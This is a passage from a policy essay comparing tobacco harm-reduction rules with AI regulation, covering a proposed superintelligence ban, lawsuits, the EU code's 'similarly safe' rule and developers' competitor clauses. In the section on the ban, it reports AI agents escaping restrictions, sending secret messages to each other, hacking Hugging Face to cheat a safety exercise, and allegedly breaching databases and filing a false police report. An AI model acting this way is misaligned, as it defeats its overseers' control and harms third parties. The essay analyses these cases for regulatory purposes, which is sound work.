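The second row holds only if the rule covers every system. If the rule exempts products already on sale, as the American test for new tobacco products does, the regulator may end up allowing only the riskier system, which no version of the precautionary principle recommends.

Allowing both never has the lowest estimated harm in these tables, because the figures leave out the cost of enforcing a ban. In the first column, it would have the lowest if that cost were more than 40 units. Most governments evidently think a complete ban on cigarettes would cost too much, so their practical choice has been whether to allow vapes alongside cigarettes.

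For future AI, the choice between the second and third columns often matters more than the choice of principle. People who want a ban tend to assume that it would work, while developers tend to assume that somebody else would build the system. A regulator has to judge whether a ban would work separately from the question of principle. The evidence from chip controls suggests that restrictions can delay riskier models but not necessarily prevent them.

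### Those who want a halt

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily do so after modification. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution.

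The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department has set safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill therefore combines two versions of the precautionary principle. It rules out superintelligence because of the worst case, and it requires developers of other advanced AI to show that their systems are safe.

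Sponsors of the proposed ban on superintelligent AI point to an incident in July 2026 in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents were taking part in a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. The incident is strong evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of agents. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because cheating on a task does not by itself show that AI would disempower humanity.

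Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The bill would prohibit developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research, so by their account the bill would outlaw models that companies already use. Supporters can answer that a ban has to apply before the dangerous system exists, since it may be too late afterwards.

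The summary's first definition poses a more serious difficulty for harm reduction because it depends on how capable a system is, whether or not people can control it. A system like the proposed Scientist AI, which would be very capable but have no goals of its own, would probably be illegal too. Someone who thinks such systems are the best protection against dangerous agents would have to oppose this part of the bill. But a definition based on controllability would require regulators to measure it, which nobody can yet do reliably for the leading models.

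The bill was unlikely to pass when its sponsors introduced it, because Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won back control in the November elections, and Casar now wants the new Congress to consider a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. A narrower ban would leave developers freer to build safer systems, provided it clearly defined recursive self-improvement. Reason found that the existing bill mentions the term only once and never defines it.

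On 12 November 2026 four non-profits, including Public Citizen, similarly asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson (2026), *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They object that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products as "inevitable". This challenges the first premise of harm reduction, because if a court can stop the riskier product, regulators have no reason to accept a safer but still risky one in its place.

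Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices. The complaint alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that no court had ruled on these allegations as of 13 November. Even if the non-profits win, the order would bind only the companies they sued. Amazon and the Chinese developers could carry on, so the result might resemble the third column of the table more than the second.

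Companies that want to slow down together face legal trouble. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit that accuses four developers of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. Whatever its merits, the suit gives developers a reason to avoid private agreements, which strengthens the case for governments to set any limit themselves.

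### Those who think precaution costs too much

James Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argued in 2023 that regulators should not favour precaution by default. His *Rules for Robots* repeats Sunstein's objection and gives the example of golden rice, a crop genetically engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, European rules on genetically modified crops delayed it by up to ten years and so led to many deaths in poor countries. The delay also had a technical cause, because the first version of the rice contained too little of the nutrient and scientists had to improve it. But the example does show that delaying a product can lead to deaths even when nobody is using a riskier one.

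Broughel also warns that a pause restrains careful developers more than reckless ones, and so may let hostile states or hackers take the lead. If that could itself cause a catastrophe, a ban would fail Steel's consistency test. Broughel is also wary of what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which someone argues that any sacrifice is justified to reduce even a remote chance of human extinction. He would therefore ask for empirical evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work.

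Broughel then sorts the possible risks of human-level AI into eight scenarios. For each, he compares prevention through regulation with resilience, which means relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with harm. He finds resilience better in four scenarios and prevention better in none, so he concludes that resilience should be the default. That doesn't follow, because counting scenarios ignores how likely each is. In two of the four scenarios that favor resilience, human-level AI is impossible or harmless. Resilience also requires people to survive the harm, yet Broughel gives the result as "prevention or resilience" even where the risk is existential and a cheap solution exists.

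Yet Broughel accepts strict regulation when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. His example is AI software that would probably give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens. So his disagreement with Sanders and Casar is partly about how likely the harm is. But Broughel's demand for empirical proof is hard to meet for a catastrophe that has never happened, and a regulator who insisted on it could act only on warning signs such as the July incident.

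### Whether endorsing a lesser evil legitimises it

Some opponents would object to promoting a safer but still risky product even if the expected benefits outweighed the harms, because official approval makes the product respectable. The philosopher Hannah Arendt expressed a general version of this worry in a 1964 essay on life under dictatorship, writing that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". Applied to regulation, this is partly a prediction that people who promote the safer product will forget it is still risky, and some of it can be tested.

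One objection is that people will hear "safer" as "safe". Light cigarettes are evidence for this, since many smokers chose them instead of quitting. With e-cigarettes, however, people in both Canada and England often overestimated the danger. Irvine cites a 2019 Canadian survey in which about six people in seven could not correctly say whether e-cigarettes contain substantially fewer toxins than cigarettes. Official approval evidently has less influence on people's beliefs than the objection assumes.

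Approval may do more to protect companies from new limits and lawsuits. A developer whose supervised agent has a government recommendation can cite it when legislators propose a limit on all agents, or when a victim sues. In California, a statute permitting supervised agents would protect developers even more. The state's supreme court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that plaintiffs can't use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted. Such a statute, unlike a recommendation, could therefore block the kind of suit that the non-profits brought in November, at least over those agents.

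Another objection is that a state that promotes a harmful product shares the blame for the harm. The usual answer is that a state also shares the blame when it withholds a safer product, as it would for HIV infections if it banned needle exchange. This answer is convincing only if the riskier activity would have continued without the safer product. If a government subsidizes a risky AI system that nobody would otherwise have built, and it could have blocked riskier systems anyway, it has caused harm without preventing greater harm.

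The objection is therefore much stronger against promoting a system than against tolerating it, and stronger for future systems than for those already in use. A regulator can answer part of it by always stating what a system is safer than. Calling a supervised agent "safer than an unsupervised agent" doesn't give people a reason to adopt one if they weren't using any agent, and it stops being a recommendation once unsupervised agents are off the market.

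## Rules that favour the safer system

A regulator who favours a safer system needs a rule that companies can follow and inspectors can check. The rule must specify what advantage the system gets and what it must be safer than. The same preference can raise or lower standards over time, depending on what the system is compared with.

### What a regulator can offer

Lighter duties cost a government very little. The EU's AI Act, for example, comes with a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers who sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. In its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), ALLAI expects signatories to face fewer audits, while other developers must prove compliance in other ways and may attract more scrutiny. But this rewards companies for following safety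 procedures, whether or not their models are safer.

Faster approval helps when the riskier product stays on sale while the safer one waits. In September 2025 the FDA started a pilot programme to speed up its review of nicotine pouches, which sit under the lip and produce no smoke. A faster review needn't be more lenient, so the main danger is that hurried staff miss something.

Taxes can follow harm more closely than a yes-or-no decision. When the British government announced a duty of £2.20 on every 10 millilitres of vaping liquid from October 2026, it planned an equal rise in the duty on every 100 cigarettes so that vaping would keep its price advantage. This approach suits nicotine because regulators can at least rank the products roughly by harm. The obvious things to tax in AI, such as computing power or revenue, measure a system's size and are poor guides to how dangerous it is.

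A government can usually favour safer systems in its own purchasing without a new law. England paid for smokers' vaping kits under Swap to Stop, and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices in February 2025. A ministry can also pay for features that ordinary customers rarely pay for, such as monitoring for misuse. If it chooses the wrong supplier, it can switch when the contract ends.

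Liability protection is harder to undo. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence against state penalties if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognised risk framework, such as NIST's. That encourages companies to look for problems. But a broader protection against lawsuits by victims would weaken one of the few reasons a company has to care about people who aren't its customers. If the safeguards failed, repealing the law would not help the people already harmed.

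A regulator can also let a company advertise that its product is safer. Since 2010, American cigarette makers have needed the FDA's permission to use words such as "light" and "mild". In 2019 the FDA allowed the maker of General, a brand of snus, to advertise that using it instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of lung cancer, heart disease and several other illnesses. The claim names the diseases and the product it is compared with, and applies only to people who switch. An equally careful claim for an AI agent would be that outside testers hijacked one version less often than another named version. The label "safe AI", like "light" on a cigarette packet, would specify neither the risk nor the comparison.

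### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed rule of this kind for AI. It sets out duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. Before selling such a model in the EU, a developer that has signed the code must assess four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of human control, and help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer must also decide whether the risks are acceptable and send a Model Report to the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on these models.

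Appendix 2 of the code lightens some of these duties for a model that is no riskier than one already on the market. The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model can qualify for lighter duties on biological weapons but not on hacking.

The developer starts by choosing a "safe reference model", which has to meet three conditions:

- It went on sale before the code came out on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
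- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models. It also assumes it for any other model if the developer has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The developer then has to show three things about the new model:

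- It creates no materially different way for the harm to come about, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant, up-to-date benchmark. The developer may disregard negligible errors and minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
- It has no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk materially.

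Where information is missing or measurements are uncertain, the developer must allow a wide enough safety margin. It must also justify the comparison in its Model Report.

The benchmark condition treats ability as a sign of danger. Suppose a developer's large model answers 60 per cent of a set of expert virology questions correctly, and its smaller version answers 45 per cent. If both have the same safeguards, the smaller one probably qualifies on biological risk. If next year's large model answers 70 per cent, it probably won't qualify, even if it refuses dangerous requests ten times as reliably. The rule therefore favours less capable systems much more than more controllable ones.

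A model that qualifies escapes these duties:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by independent evaluators | Required, unless the developer can't find qualified ones | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Required | Not required for that risk |
| Updating the Model Report every six months | Required for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies on every risk |
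| Publishing a summary of the Model Report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The developer still has to run its own tests, add safeguards, report serious incidents and find the risks acceptable before release. The rule mainly removes outside scrutiny. This saves time and money, but outside evaluators are the people most likely to notice that a model is less similar than its developer believes.

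If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because researchers discover a serious flaw in it, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. The developer must keep the risks acceptable throughout.

The code also appears to prevent small increases from adding up. If each model could be 2 per cent more capable than the last and then serve as the reference for the next, ten releases would add about 22 per cent. But a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, so a model that used the exemptions cannot serve as the next reference.

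### Why it mostly helps a developer's own models

Developers rarely know enough about a rival's model to use it as a reference. OpenAI can't inspect Claude's weights, for example. Published test results are a poor substitute. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, finds in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that developers' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Open weights would help, but a full assessment may also need details they don't reveal, such as how the developer trained the model.

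Such a rule therefore typically benefits an established developer that releases a smaller version of a model it has already assessed. A new company with a more controllable design would struggle to prove that its model is as safe as the market leader's. A similar rule would have done little for the many early e-cigarette companies that had no connection with the cigarette industry.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

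There is no prominent public example of a developer relying on the similarly safe rule. Developers may still be using it without the public knowing, because they send their justification to the AI Office and the rule exempts them from publishing a summary. The public then depends on the Office to check each comparison. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July.

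### Comparing with a competitor's weaker safeguards

The EU rule compares a new model with one that is supposed to be acceptably safe. Several developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. They justify this in terms of marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a stated baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI, the tools available in an earlier year, the company's previous model or a competitor's model.

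Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief, examined the safety frameworks in which developers set out how they will handle severe risks. Of the 13 organisations that had published one by October 2025, at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors:

| Developer | Version | How another model could affect its safeguards |
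|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its required safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
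| Meta | February 2025 | It counts a model as a critical risk only if the catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Some of this wording has changed. Google had already removed a broader statement that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta issued a revised framework in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 with one that separates the measures it will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry.

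OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The clause on competitors therefore covers a danger that OpenAI thinks already exists.

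As conditions of using that clause, OpenAI promises to confirm rigorously that the risk has changed, announce any adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The last promise is weak if the competitor has published its model's weights, because users can remove that model's safeguards, and almost any protection would be stronger than what remains.

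The reasoning resembles the first premise of harm reduction. If a terrorist can already get help from another company's model, a developer's strict safeguards may prevent very little harm while inconveniencing honest users. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, concedes that other laboratories do many of the things he criticises in OpenAI's framework, but replies that "Reality does not grade on a curve." Showing that a developer is no worse than its rivals does not show that its model is safe enough.

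### What a developer would have to verify

Williams and colleagues break the developer's claim into three steps:

1. Establish that the competitor's model has passed the danger threshold.
2. Establish that it lacks equivalent safeguards.
3. Establish that lowering one's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

Each step is difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold, and it can hardly be more certain about a competitor's model. Competitors may also keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't always infer them from how the model behaves. Companies under commercial pressure have a motive to overestimate their own safeguards and underestimate their rivals'.

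Even with perfect information, total risk can rise because more people use a poorly protected model. Suppose one chatbot handles 20 million conversations a month and gives dangerous medical advice in 10 of every million. A larger one with better safeguards handles 100 million and gives such advice in one of every million. Together they give dangerous advice 300 times a month. If the larger chatbot's developer weakens its safeguards to match the smaller one's, the total rises to 1,200, although neither chatbot is riskier per conversation than the smaller one already was.

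Misuse is different, because one unguarded model may be enough for a determined criminal. But Williams and colleagues point out that total misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Someone who would not have found or managed to run an obscure open-weight model might succeed with a famous chatbot that has dropped its protections.

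Risks of losing control add up across models, as in the earlier example of ten AI systems. Williams and colleagues also write that escaped models might exchange code or strategies, which could increase the danger further.

Small increases in risk can accumulate too. Suppose six developers each relax their safeguards enough to raise total risk by 5 per cent, an increase each considers too small to matter. Once all six have done this, total risk is 34 per cent higher. After five such rounds, it is more than four times its original level.

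Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each company can argue that he would have fallen ill without the exposure at its mine, but some courts would hold all five liable. Meta's test has a similar weakness. If either of two models could help a terrorist carry out the same attack, neither would count as a critical risk, because the attack doesn't depend on one particular model.

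The case for judging a model against its competitors is most convincing when the risk is theft. The EU code exempts a model from its security duties if the model is less capable than at least one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. But the exemption covers more models as open-weight models improve. If they remain about eight months behind the frontier, as CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading closed model would qualify about eight months after its release. The exemption is also doubtful for a model that is weaker overall but stronger at something dangerous, such as virology.

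### How a relative standard moves

Suppose every AI system on sale does 100 units of harm a year. Each year one developer releases a system that does 10 per cent less harm than the safest so far. Another, outside the regulator's reach, releases one that does 10 per cent more than the least safe. The most harm that a regulated system may do then depends on the comparator:

| Year | No worse than the safest system | No worse than the least safe system | No worse than the least safe system, and never above 110 |
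|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 81 | 121 | 110 |
| 3 | 73 | 133 | 110 |
| 5 | 59 | 161 | 110 |

A relative standard tied to the safest system can only become stricter, and it tightens faster the more developers compete on safety, while one tied to the least safe system can only become looser.

The limit loosens only if a developer exceeds it first. If every developer obeyed the rule exactly, nobody could sell a system worse than the worst one already on sale, and the limit would stay at 100. But AI has developers in many countries, and anyone can publish weights online. Small measurement errors would also loosen the limit if regulators always gave developers the benefit of the doubt.

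Tying the limit to the safest system also has a drawback. The expert panel scored nicotine patches and gum as slightly less harmful than e-cigarettes, so a rule that every new product must match the safest one would have kept e-cigarettes off the market, even though many smokers who don't like patches will switch to vaping. Similarly, an AI model that refuses almost every request would be very safe but unhelpful. The limit has to be based on a product that does the same job well enough for people to use it.

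European rail regulation has a more practical version. Williams and colleagues mention a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be globally at least as good as existing ones. "Globally" means that engineers can accept a slightly higher risk in one part of a system if they reduce risk elsewhere. As safer trains and signals enter service, they become the standard for the next ones.

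EU rail law also restricts which systems can serve as a reference. Under a 2013 regulation, they must have proved acceptably safe in use and still qualify for approval today. An engineer therefore can't justify a new signal by comparing it with an old one that inspectors would now reject. The EU's AI code is looser, because a model that went on sale before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having completed the code's assessment.

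A regulator can also compare new systems with what was available on a fixed date, so that the standard neither tightens nor loosens. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, does this for one level of biological and chemical risk. A model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. A competitor's reckless release in 2027 therefore can't make the risk that a new model adds appear smaller.

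### Rules that favour the riskier product by accident

American tobacco law also uses a fixed date, but with a much worse comparator. Cigarettes on sale on 15 February 2007 could stay on the market without the review that new products face. A company can introduce a new cigarette by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one of those older products, meaning that it is the same in the relevant ways or its differences raise no new questions for public health. Hardly any e-cigarettes were on sale in the United States by that date, so most must pass the public-health test instead.

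A cigarette therefore only has to be about as dangerous as another cigarette, while a much less harmful e-cigarette has to pass a much harder test. Congress made the exemption because millions of people already smoked and an immediate ban would have been very hard to enforce. But the exemption has no end date, so cigarettes keep this advantage unless Congress or the FDA removes it.

The EU's AI Act gives older products more time, too. Developers of general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Newer models had to comply from release, although the AI Office couldn't fine their developers until August 2026. Similarly, 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that systems producing synthetic text, images or sound had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output if they were on the market before 2 August 2026, while newer ones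 got no extra time.

These delays are easier to defend than the American exemption because they end. Developers can't always add a safeguard to an old model quickly, and AI companies replace their products far more often than cigarette makers do. Open-weight models are the exception, because old copies will keep working without the new safeguard.

The Act exempts developers who publish a model's weights under a free licence from preparing certain technical documents for regulators and customers, on the theory that much of the information is already public. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so the most dangerous open-weight models face the same documentation requirements as closed ones.

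The code gives open weights a less obvious advantage. A developer that keeps a powerful model's weights private must protect them from hackers, spies and its own staff, but this duty ends once it publishes them, since anyone can then download them. Publication therefore saves the developer money, but it also makes misuse harder to stop. The developer must still judge whether the risks are acceptable given how it plans to release the model, and the code's design depends on that judgment being strict.

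### Keeping a minimum beneath the preference

It is safest for regulators to favour a less risky product only if it already meets an absolute standard. British vaping rules work this way. The limits on nicotine strength and tank size apply to every e-cigarette, regardless of how much more dangerous cigarettes are, and the government encourages smokers to switch only to products within those limits.

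The EU's similarly safe rule also keeps an absolute minimum, since a developer must find a model's risks acceptable no matter which other model it resembles. But the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody holds them accountable for these choices. She proposes a public classification that would reveal the choices without dictating them. That would help outsiders compare developers, but a company could disclose a low standard and still meet it. The minimum will constrain developers only if the AI Office is willing to reject criteria that are too weak.

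Two of OpenAI's rules could conflict. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. Under the clause on competitors, OpenAI could lower its safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. If the acceptable level stays fixed, the clause only lets OpenAI give up protection beyond what that level requires. But if the company also considers competitors when setting that level, there is no fixed minimum. Meta's test has no fixed minimum, because its threshold depends on what other models can do.

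Taxes, faster reviews and purchasing preferences don't set a minimum safety standard, so a regulator has to set one separately. For AI agents, it might require every agent on sale to obey a stop command in at least 999 of 1,000 independent tests. Among the agents that pass, those that keep full records of their actions could report to the regulator once a year instead of twice. An agent would lose this advantage after a serious incident. Agents already on sale would have two years to pass the same test. The figure of 999 is only an illustration and might be far too low for an agent that controls a power station.

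The minimum also has to apply to the riskier product. No ordinary cigarette could meet a strict limit on tar and carbon monoxide, so governments that aren't prepared to ban cigarettes exempt them from any standard that would make them safe. If those governments hold e-cigarettes to a very strict standard, they protect cigarettes from competition. AI regulators can still avoid this with unreleased systems if they set the minimum before millions of people depend on a system that can't meet it.
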